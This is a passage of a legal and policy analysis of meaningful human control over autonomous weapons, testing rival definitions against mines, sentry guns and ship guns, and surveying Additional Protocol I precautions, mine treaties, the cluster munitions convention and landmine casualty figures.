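- *An anti-personnel mine.* A soldier buries a pressure mine beside a path, arms it and leaves. It stays live until somebody treads on it.
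- *A sentry gun in supervised mode.* The gun guards a closed strip of land along a border. It warns anyone who enters and then fires, unless the operator stops it. The operator has a clear camera picture and several minutes.
- *A ship gun in supervised mode.* The captain switches the gun on at sea when an attack seems likely. It fires at fast objects on course for the ship, and the crew have only seconds to stop it.

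Few of the writers applied their accounts to all three, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from what each account demands.

| Account | Mine | Sentry gun | Ship gun | Is a human veto required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably passes | Not always; long-running weapons may need a way to intervene |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Fails | Passes only if the operator's awareness is "full" | Fails | Yes |
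| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass | Can pass | Passes | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Allowed after senior review | Allowed without senior review | No |
| Sharkey's scale | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Yes, since Sharkey finds even level 4 too weak |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails | Passes | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Fails | Can pass | Passes | Probably, if the targets are people; not always for objects |
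| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking, can pass tracing | Depends on the operator | Usually passes | No |

A landmine meets most of Horowitz and Scharre's definition. The soldier who lays it makes a conscious decision, the fuse is simple and well tested, and training can cover everything the mine does. Only the second component, that the soldier know enough to use the weapon lawfully, causes difficulty. The soldier may know enough in a fenced area that everyone has left, at least for a while, but not beside a path that villagers use. If the mine stays live for years, even the judgement about the fenced area becomes doubtful, because nobody knows who will live nearby by then. But none of the three components requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon once it is in place.

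Mines meet the tracing condition for much the same reason. A soldier can understand a pressure fuse completely, while most operators don't understand image-recognition software that well. Mines fail the tracking condition because they react only to weight, so a mine would explode under a child even if everyone involved in laying it had the strongest reasons to prevent that.

Whether a sentry gun meets Article 36's requirement for positive action by the operator depends on what counts as one attack. If the attack begins when the operator switches the gun on for the night, the gun meets the requirement. If each intruder is a separate attack, it fails, because in supervised mode it can shoot without the operator doing anything. The second reading fits the group's aims better, since the operator needs to consider each time whether a stranger is a soldier, a defector or a farmer. A burst of missiles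 aimed at one ship is easier to treat as a single event. Even in 2013, Article 36 acknowledged the argument that a ship gun can be lawful if its operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works, but complained that British policy did not define those limits.

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the operator with several minutes fails and the crew with a few seconds pass, because the operator's targets are people, who may surrender, and the crew's are missiles. This result looks backwards if control means the ability to stop the weapon. Their wording does not make the distinction between targets clearly enough, since they allow level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions" and a border gun is arguably defensive too. But they explicitly place South Korea's SGR-A1 at level 3, and all their level 4 examples shoot at projectiles.

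The ship gun also passes only if we count a veto that the crew can almost never use to stop the first burst. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this. They suggest that such guns may need a special regime, perhaps with displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such displays could help a crew that has half a minute to decide, but not one that has three seconds. For this one weapon, they therefore formally require a veto but in effect accept control before activation.

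Boulanin and colleagues are more open about that exchange and more lenient about the sentry gun. They would accept an operator who supervises the gun, if the operator always knows what is going on and has time to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini require the operator to approve the shot. The difference matters most when an intruder is surrendering and a distracted operator does nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument is the better one for a gun on a quiet border, because people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. The case for supervised mode is stronger if a mass attack is likely.

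ICRAC's 2014 standard produces the least practical result, because it rules out Phalanx, a ship's gun built to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini's report, which ICRAC published in 2019, lists Phalanx among the acceptable exceptions. By then the campaigners had moved closer to their critics on ship guns, but not on guns that shoot at people.

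An anti-personnel mine fails any account of meaningful human control that requires a human veto over strikes on people, even if the mine has a better sensor or a timer. Under the approach of Boulanin and colleagues, an anti-vehicle mine might be one of the narrow cases that need no supervisor, if it is laid on a closed road, has a target profile that only tanks fit, and stays active for a short time.

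### Whether the phrase is too vague

If an anti-personnel mine can pass one definition of meaningful human control and fail another, a state that endorses the phrase has not committed itself to much. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude", seeming to settle the problem while people still meant different things by it, and at worst could lead to flawed policy. China complained more mildly at the UN talks in 2018 that such concepts were "rather general" and needed elaborating.

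Article 36 replied that focusing criticism on the word "meaningful" was misguided, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague until somebody specifies what kind of control they refer to. The group had chosen "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still had to define, and it presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. It also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because no state had come up with it.

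Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and see the ambiguity as an advantage. Governments with little technical knowledge could understand the phrase, and governments that disagreed about a ban could all use it. It also let them discuss what people should do without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins, a question on which experts had made little progress. The diplomatic record gives this some support. Many states took up the idea quickly, while the call for a ban drew much less interest. By 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that people must stay involved to some extent, though not all of them used the phrase.

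The defence works well for the start of the talks but less well for what followed. States agreed in 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, and Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the consensus went no further. They repeated the point two years later in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, calling the content of the requirement "far from settled". According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there is no consensus even on the threshold a weapon would have to meet. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that existing law at least sets a minimum, but that leaves room for most of the disagreements in the table.

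The UN drafters now write "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which by Article 36's reasoning is no more precise than the phrase it replaces. A better adjective would not help much. The drafters could narrow the dispute by stating whether an operator must approve strikes on people, and for how long and over what area a single human decision may cover a weapon's strikes.

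## What the laws of war require before and during an attack

If existing law already requires a human veto, the UN drafters only have to write that duty down rather than create a new one. Whether it does depends mostly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Article 57 doesn't mention a power to stop each strike, but it can require one where an attacker could feasibly have it. Lawyers disagree about how often that is feasible.

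### Article 57, duty by duty

The main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that this could realistically mean only senior commanders. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that most states now take a wider view. The British manual, for example, extends responsibility down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The duties apply to anyone with any discretion over how to carry out the attack, including engineers who choose where to put a mine and the operator of a sentry gun.

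Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a hotel does so only while troops are using it. The operator of a sentry gun can study the person on the screen before allowing a shot. Engineers can find out who normally uses a road before they mine it, but they can't look at the vehicle that will set off the mine.

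Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimize it. A commander who wants to close a forest road could lay a victim-activated mine, post soldiers with a command-detonated one, or fell trees across the road. If soldiers could close the road at little extra risk to themselves, the commander would struggle to justify using the victim-activated mine where civilians travel.

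Next, attackers must weigh the harm they expect to civilians against the military advantage. The ICRC includes indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, such as a district losing water after a strike damages its supply. The advantage can also change. Blocking the road may help the army greatly when it expects an enemy advance and hardly at all after the enemy has gone home, but the mine will explode in either case.

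Several states say attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those of several loitering munitions sent to destroy one air defence system, but insists that such an attack must have definite limits. On that reasoning, a commander might assess together a row of mines laid to stop one column of tanks, but could not use the value of stopping that column to justify an unrelated explosion a month later.

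Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. According to the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), some states and experts infer from this duty that a person must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to veto its attacks. Others reject that inference, and both sides can find support in the rule's wording.

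### "Feasible" and "if it becomes apparent"

The word "feasible" was a compromise. A 1973 draft offered negotiators two versions of the duty to verify, under which attackers either "shall ensure" that their targets are military objectives or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. According to Sari, Britain objected that "shall ensure" set an unrealistic, absolute standard, and Belgium argued that the duty concerned the attacker's efforts, not the result.

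States such as Britain, Canada and Germany have declared that humanitarian and military considerations both count in deciding which precautions are practicable. An attacker may consider the danger to soldiers who would have to take a closer look, or the other demands on a reconnaissance aircraft. An attacker who has taken every practicable precaution can therefore hit civilians by mistake without breaking Article 57.

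States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari collects the standards in national manuals:

| State | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | The attacker has "reasonable certainty" |
| United States | The attacker believes it honestly and in good faith, and not on "mere speculation" |
| United Kingdom | There is no "substantial doubt" |

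Sari thinks there should be no fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty needed depends on how much the attack would achieve and how bad a mistake would be. That makes sense for a soldier, who can demand better evidence before shooting at a figure near a village than at one inside an enemy trench. It is harder to apply to a gun in unsupervised mode, because whoever programs the gun has to set a threshold before anyone knows what is at stake in a particular shot.

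The words "if it becomes apparent" also limit the duty to cancel, because somebody has to notice the problem. A soldier with a remote control who sees a school bus approaching a mine must switch the mine off if there is time. But the duty doesn't arise if the engineers left a week ago and nobody is watching the road. Read on its own, the rule would therefore give armies an incentive not to monitor their mines.

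The other duties partly close that gap. The ICRC says attackers must gather and analyse up-to-date information until they launch the attack and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. An army that could easily put a camera on the road therefore cannot avoid its duty by choosing not to use one. But if watching the road would expose soldiers to enemy fire, the army may have a good argument that doing so was not feasible.

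Some states object that a general duty to supervise would make "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall them. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also report the objection that a human supervisor adds little when machines fight at machine speed, and that an automated air defence may sometimes take better precautions than a person. These are good reasons not to read a universal veto into Article 57. The missile argument is weaker, though, for weapons that search for their own targets.

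### When laying a mine becomes an attack

Most of these duties concern "attacks", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't cover when an attack begins or ends. That hardly matters for a rifle, but it matters for a mine, which may explode weeks after somebody lays it.

The negotiators noticed this problem, and according to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, their general feeling was that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. This leaves open when the attack begins. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that the danger could begin when a soldier lays the mine, or only when a person or vehicle approaches it. A mine under a busy path seems to endanger people as soon as it is live, while one in an empty valley may endanger nobody until a shepherd arrives.

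Another possible test is based on the act that sets the attack in motion. *Amended Protocol II*, the 1996 treaty text on mines, repeats part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it bans indiscriminate "use" instead and defines this as a kind of "placement". The drafters may have meant that placing a mine is an attack, and the ICRC relies on the text to support this view. But they may equally have avoided the word "attack" because they were not sure that placing a mine was one.

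Others say the attack begins much later. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, concludes that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote the United States telling the UN talks in 2019 that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

| When the attack begins | PARM mine on a forest road | Sentry gun in supervised mode |
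|---|---|---|
| At activation | When engineers arm the mine | When the operator switches on supervised mode |
| When the weapon directly endangers someone | When engineers arm the mine, or when a vehicle comes near | When the gun starts searching, when it detects a person, or when it picks that person to shoot |
| When the weapon releases force | When a vehicle sets off the mine | When the gun fires |

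Practice in criminal cases gives the earlier dates some support. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles legal materials for war crimes cases, lists placing mines, along with firing a missile and placing a bomb, among the types of evidence that a person "directed an attack". But mine-laying can be evidence of an attack without being the moment the attack starts.

The choice affects the engineers' duties less than one might expect. Article 57 applies to people who plan an attack, so they must take precautions before it begins, whenever that is. Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, whether or not these count as attacks. On any of these views, if an army learns on the tenth day that refugees have started using the forest road, it must do what it can to protect them, perhaps by closing the road or sending engineers to remove the mine.

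The choice matters much more for when somebody must finish the legal checks. If the attack starts at activation, it is natural to require a complete judgement by then. If it starts when the weapon fires, the checks can continue until then, but with a mine nobody is there to make them.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that a new attack requires new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one may not. This distinction matters for weapons that soldiers can switch off and on again. Suppose a soldier sets the new PARM to "safe" while a convoy of refugees passes and then presses "arm". Requiring a new assessment would be sensible, since the soldier has just learned that civilians use the road.

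### Judging every strike at activation

The ICRC considers that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which people can be sure of judging whether the attack is lawful. It writes in the 2026 edition of its paper that these judgements "cannot be delegated to machine processes". When judging every possible strike in advance, the user must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before the weapon fires.

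Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a month, so the area, duration and number of strikes have to be limited. The targets also have to be things whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. This is why the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

People are much harder to judge in advance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is taking part in hostilities. A camera would record the same theft in either case. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine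 realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

Some lawyers reasoned about mines in a similar way before Additional Protocol I existed. *The Law of Land Mine Warfare* describes Professor Greenspan's view that an army could lawfully use mines to protect a position or slow a pursuing enemy. He objected to mines that a raiding party laid in enemy territory, because the raiders would generally have no way to ensure that the mines spared civilians. In effect, he was asking whether the people who laid a mine had any control over who came near it.

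A PARM can pass the ICRC's test on a closed road in an evacuated district, especially if the engineers set a short timer. On a road that farmers use, the engineers would have to rule out any civilian vehicle that might press hard enough on the cable. An anti-personnel mine would pass only if they could rule out civilians, the wounded and anyone who wanted to surrender, which is nearly impossible beside a path.

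A sentry gun in unsupervised mode has almost the same problem as the anti-personnel mine, because a soldier may walk into even a closed strip to surrender. In supervised mode, the operator can stop the shot if the forecast was wrong. But the ICRC would still want the user to judge the possible strikes when switching the gun on, which is sensible because the operator may not react in time.

### Whether anyone can verify a target in advance

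Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation if the weapon has not yet picked one. He divides verification into four elements:

1. *Gathering information* about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. *Assessing reliability*, which means deciding how far to trust that information.
3. *Legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether something of this kind is a lawful target.
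4. *Individuation*, which means confirming that the particular person or object about to be struck is one that the earlier steps cover.

The fourth element causes the difficulty. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Sari finds the same focus on particular targets in the treaty's wording, military manuals and court decisions. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, the appeal judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and required the people targeted in each incident to be examined separately. NATO doctrine likewise requires a final identification of the target just before the strike.

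Sari uses the Harpy, the loitering munition that attacks radars, to show how people and machines can divide the work. People do the legal characterisation before launch by deciding which radar signatures belong to hostile air defences. The Harpy then detects a signal, compares it with its stored signatures and confirms a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon breaks off the attack.

On this reading, the duty to verify lasts until the strike, which could support a human veto. Sari instead concludes that a machine may carry out part of the duty, and possibly all of it, while the people who planned the attack remain responsible. He reasons that if part of verification has to take place after activation, and only humans may do it, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. Some scholars accept that, but neither the ICRC nor most states do.

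He does, however, read Article 57 as requiring people to take part if they could feasibly verify the target and would do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. If the delay would destroy the military advantage, he allows the machine to do everything, provided that it is accurate enough and its military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

The choice between banning all autonomous weapons and letting machines verify targets is less stark than Sari suggests. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a good forecast can be evidence about a target that nobody has seen yet. If a navy has confirmed that only warships are inside a closed stretch of sea, it has good evidence that any ship its weapon strikes there will be a warship. But Sari is right that a forecast cannot replace looking at the target, and forecasts become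 less reliable as time passes.

The reliability of a match also depends on which features the machine measures. Sari says the Harpy looks for the feature that makes its target lawful, a hostile radar's signal. By contrast, he says, a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, would recognise vehicles by learned features that only tend to go with being a military target.

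A pressure mine does much worse than either, because weight is very weak evidence of whether a target is lawful. Sari treats mines as weapons that only react to whatever sets them off, and does not apply his argument to them in detail, though they are a hard case for it. A person identifies an ordinary guided missile's target before launch, but neither a person nor a machine ever identifies a mine's particular victim as a lawful target. If Article 57 always requires that step, using even a carefully laid anti-vehicle mine violates the article. States that consider such mines lawful have to accept that engineers can sometimes do enough in advance to comply, which is close to the ICRC's position.

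The two approaches lead to much the same result for a sentry gun on a quiet border. The ICRC doubts that a machine can judge people at all. Under Sari's test, an operator with several minutes and a good camera can verify the target better than a sensor that recognises heat and movement, so the operator has to look. If a gun became better than its operators at recognising surrender, Sari would let it decide in some circumstances, but the ICRC would not.

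Sari applies the same reasoning to the weighing of civilian harm, since nobody can estimate the harm from a strike without knowing where it will land. He sees three options: the weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, assess the harm itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. A pressure mine can't do any of these. Sari admits that the first option is slow and that current machines are not good enough for the second. Breaking off is the most practical option for a gun that guards an empty strip of land, but a weapon that did so in a town would hardly ever fire.

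### When an attacker may have to choose a weapon that people can stop

Even without a general duty to keep a veto, the duty to choose suitable weapons can sometimes require one. The ICRC argues that attackers cannot skip a precaution because they chose an autonomous weapon that makes it impossible. If they could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene or leaves time for a warning, and this would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it. A commander with two autonomous weapons may have to choose the one that people can quickly switch off.

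Suppose an army has both the old PARM and the new version with a remote control. If a soldier will be close enough to watch the road, the commander should normally choose the new one. If nobody will stay to watch, the remote control cannot protect the driver of a school bus, and the commander would do better to compare the mines' sensors and timers. For a sentry gun, the same reasoning favours approval mode whenever the operator has time to examine each intruder, but it does not require approval mode on a ship that would probably be sunk before its crew could decide.

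A weakness of this argument is that what is feasible for a commander depends on what the government has bought. If the depot contains only old PARMs, the commander can't choose a remote-controlled one. A state could therefore keep a human veto infeasible for years by not buying weapons that allow it.

The ICRC tries to deal with this at the design stage. It says autonomous weapons must let the user monitor the situation, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A weapon without these features must have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it if that mechanism fails, such as a battery that runs down. The weapon should stop working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

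These mechanisms protect people who use the road after the battle, but not a family that arrives while the mine is live. The ICRC acknowledges that such features do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. By accepting them as an alternative to intervention, it also accepts that some lawful weapons will have no human veto. The ICRC derives the design requirement from the duty to cancel an attack, but it also wants a new treaty to spell the requirement out. In that treaty, it asks for human supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". This suggests the requirement is not yet firmly settled in existing law.

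### Legal review before a weapon enters service

States must also review new weapons long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The ICRC says reviewers can do this only if they can understand and predict how the weapon will behave. It compares using a weapon whose effects nobody can explain or predict to "blind firing", and considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature. It is especially worried about weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. Predictability alone is not enough, because reviewers can predict exactly how much weight will set off a pressure mine without being able to predict who will step on it.

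States must also carry out a new review when a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has. There would be a strong case for one if an army unlocked automatic fire on a sentry gun that had always needed an operator's approval, or restored the battle override that the US Army removed from Spider. Such reviews could catch some changes that outsiders would never see.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that these reviews have no international oversight and no agreed standards. A government that believes Article 57 requires a veto over strikes on people can reject a sentry gun that lacks one, while a neighbour that reads the article more loosely can approve and buy the same gun.

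### What follows if existing law is enough

The United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons and that states do not need a new binding treaty. Neither government reads Article 57 as requiring a human veto, although a state that did could, in principle, also consider existing law sufficient. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite both among the states that think the necessary amount of human involvement depends on what technology can do in a given setting. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons would reduce accidental attacks on civilians because they remove human error.

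On this view, an army needs a human veto only while the machine makes mistakes that a person would catch. That is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles, where a tired operator can easily do more harm than good. For weapons that target people, the argument holds only if the machine can recognise surrender, wounds and civilian status about as reliably as an attentive person, and the sentry guns that armies have used could not do that.

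Even under the American and Russian reading, Article 57 still imposes obligations. In an armed conflict, an army whose operator has nine minutes to study a man walking towards a fence would find it very hard to argue that checking him was not feasible. Existing law can therefore require a human decision in that case, although the army judges feasibility first and defends its judgement later.

The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing for decisions about what armies may build. States disagree about when an attack begins, how certain the attacker must be and whether a machine may verify a target, and the answers determine whether a weapon needs a veto. The laws of war work elsewhere despite vague words such as "feasible", and no treaty could replace all such words. But states did not think general rules were enough for mines, so they limited where armies may lay them and how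 long they may stay live, and most states agreed not to have anti-personnel mines at all.

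## How mine treaties limit weapons that nobody supervises

The mine treaties before 1997 allow mines to be used even if nobody can stop one from exploding under a particular person, and rely on other safeguards. Most states agreed to the 1997 ban because they decided those safeguards were not enough for antipersonnel mines.

| Treaty | Weapons | What it puts in place of a veto | Operative words |
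|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Sea mines that explode on contact | Mines that become harmless once they drift; warnings to ships | "harmless one hour at most" after the layer loses control |
| CCW Protocol II, 1980 | Landmines and booby-traps | Maps and warnings; for scattered mines, a map or an off mechanism | Off when a mine will "no longer serve the military purpose" |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | The same | For anti-personnel mines, guarded fences or reliable timers | "monitored by military personnel" |
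| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Victim-activated anti-personnel mines | A complete ban | "never under any circumstances" |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Bombs and shells that release smaller explosives | A ban, with an exception for some sensor-guided weapons | "detect and engage a single target object" |

### The one-hour rule at sea

A drifting contact mine may sink a neutral merchant ship far from where the mine was laid. The delegates who met at The Hague in 1907 conceded in the preamble to their treaty that it was then "impossible to forbid" such mines (in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian).

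The treaty rules cover weapons that leave the place or path somebody chose for them. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine may stay live, but must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

For mines that stay anchored, the treaty relies mainly on precautions and warnings. Navies must do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", which the treaty does not define. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. After the war, they must do their utmost to remove their mines.

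The one-hour rule counts keeping watch over mines as a kind of control, and requires the mines to become harmless within an hour after the watch ends. A crew that stays nearby can warn ships off or recover the mines, but it can't stop a mine that a ship has already hit, so "control" in this rule cannot mean a veto.

The treaty has serious gaps. It applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and states whose mines did not meet its standard had only to convert them "as soon as possible". The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. But the article concludes that the treaty has shaped customary law on sea mines.

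### Fences, guards and timers on land

The CCW's first rules on landmines, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980), let armies scatter mines by artillery or from aircraft only in areas with military objectives. Armies also had to either record the location of these mines accurately or fit each one with a mechanism that made it harmless once it had no further military use. The mechanism could be automatic or remote-controlled.

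A remote control could in principle provide a veto, but the protocol required it to work only once the mine was no longer militarily useful. The protocol did not require a remote control if the army had an accurate map of the mines.

*Amended Protocol II* is much stricter about anti-personnel mines. When an army lays them by hand, it can use mines without timers only inside a marked area. Soldiers must monitor the area, and it must have a fence or other barrier, to ensure "the effective exclusion of civilians". The army must clear the mines before it leaves, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

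The guards protect people by keeping them out. If a child gets through the fence, a guard can shout but can't stop the mine from exploding. The army may also stop guarding the area if enemy action forces it out, and both sides may easily lose track of a minefield that changes hands in battle.

The protocol requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that an army lays outside guarded areas or scatters from a distance. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable by exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

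These are standards for design and construction, and the protocol sets up no inspectors to check that mines meet them. The protocol came into force in December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, and states could delay applying the standards to older mines for up to nine years after that.

A special rule covers mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, such as a Claymore with a tripwire. Soldiers may use one for up to 72 hours without a fence or a timer if the mine is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers watch the area. This rule keeps people closer to the mine than any other rule in the protocol does, but the soldiers' job is still to keep civilians away from the wire.

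The protocol places few limits on anti-vehicle mines. Hand-laid ones need neither a fence nor a timer, though the army must record them, take feasible precautions and deal with them after the fighting. The 40-day limit on the German PARM is therefore more than the protocol requires. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a timer only "to the extent feasible". According to the United Nations record, China said at the closing session in 1996 that it did not read this as a ban on scattered anti-vehicle mines that lack effective self-destruction. The wording partly supports China's reading, since a state can always argue that a better mine was not feasible.

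The definition of a scattered mine leaves another gap, because it excludes mines delivered from less than 500 metres away by a system on land. This exception would probably cover a truck-mounted dispenser that throws mines a short distance. It does not cover drones, since the protocol counts any mine dropped from an aircraft as scattered. Armed forces have begun to deliver anti-personnel mines by drone, which MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) calls a growing humanitarian concern.

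### What a time limit does to the risk

Suppose a minefield has a 0.5 per cent chance of harming a civilian on any given day, independently of other days. The chance of a day without a civilian casualty is 0.995, so the chance of at least one casualty over *n* days is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| How long the field stays live | Chance of at least one civilian casualty |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 14% |
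| 120 days | 45% |
| 1 year | 84% |
| 10 years | Over 99.99% |

Under the 1996 reliability figures, some mines may outlast their timers. In the worst permitted case, every mine stays live for 30 days, a tenth last until day 120, and one in 1,000 works indefinitely. If the risk is proportional to the number of live mines, the daily chance of a casualty falls to 0.05 per cent after the first month and to 0.0005 per cent after the fourth. The chance of at least one casualty over ten years is then about 19 per cent, compared with near certainty without timers.

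That is a very large improvement. But about 70 per cent of the remaining risk falls in the first 30 days, when the mines are working as the army intended and the timer does not yet protect a farmer who steps on one.

Unlike a timer, a fence lowers the daily risk without ending it. If the army fits no timers but its fence and guards cut the daily risk by nine tenths, the chance of at least one casualty after ten years is still 84 per cent, the same as after one year without fence or guards. An army that plans to keep a minefield for a long time therefore has to guard it extremely well, and as carefully in the tenth year as in the first.

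In practice, the daily risk from mines changes over time. It falls if villagers learn which path to avoid, but it may rise again after a war, when the mines are no longer useful to anyone, because returning refugees may not know about the path.

### The 1997 ban and what it leaves out

The Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Treaty, bans its members from using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an article on an independent news site. States cannot attach reservations when they join.

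The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by who or what sets it off. Canada's law, published by Justice Canada, follows the treaty closely and covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to explode because a person is present, comes near or touches it. *Amended Protocol II* covers only mines "primarily designed" to explode this way. Under that wording, a state might keep a mine that a person could set off by claiming that it was mainly for vehicles. The 1997 treaty dropped the word "primarily".

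The definition leaves out two kinds of mine:

- *Command-detonated mines.* These include a Claymore that a soldier fires by hand.
- *Anti-vehicle mines.* These remain outside the ban even with an anti-handling device, which makes the mine explode when somebody tampers with it. Some people can therefore still set off a lawful mine, and a deminer is the most likely victim.

For its members, the treaty bans any mine that a footstep can set off, even one that reliably destroys itself after four hours, but it does not ban anti-vehicle mines that last for 40 years. Members may still use mines meant for people only if somebody decides to fire them.

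### Why a sensor can make a cluster munition lawful

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Those that fail to explode on landing can lie there for years and kill people much as mines do. The 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, but its definition, reproduced by the Australian Parliament, leaves out a weapon that has all of these features:

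- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The third feature is striking in a debate about autonomous weapons because no person picks the target or can veto the strike. A submunition that explodes wherever it lands is illegal for member states, but one that searches for a target with its own sensor may be lawful. States whose main objection was to machines choosing targets would probably not have written this exception.

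The same clause of the convention explains that the exception is for weapons built to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The sensor helps with the first problem, and the two electronic features help with the second. The low limit on the number of submunitions also helps, because someone who fires a shell with two submunitions at a column of tanks has a far better idea of what they will hit than someone who scatters hundreds.

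The convention doesn't say how good the sensor has to be. "A single target object" could be a tractor as easily as a tank, so the attacker still has to know what is in the area. Like a timer on a mine, the five features reduce the harm a weapon can do unsupervised, and the general laws of war cover the rest.

### Casualties and compliance

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes the Landmine Monitor, an annual count of people killed or injured by mines and other explosives left over from war. It recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 per cent were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government.

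UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that the total was 10 per cent higher than in 2024, when the Monitor counted 6,279 casualties. The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. Common Dreams cites 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was roughly 9 per cent above average.

Casualty totals are a poor test of the ban, even when they are above the long-run average, because they also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. Just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, and neither country has joined the treaty.

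Stockpiles and clearance are a fairer test. Global Rift, citing the 2026 Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports at least 65 states and other areas, but this includes places where mines are only suspected, so the counts may not be comparable.

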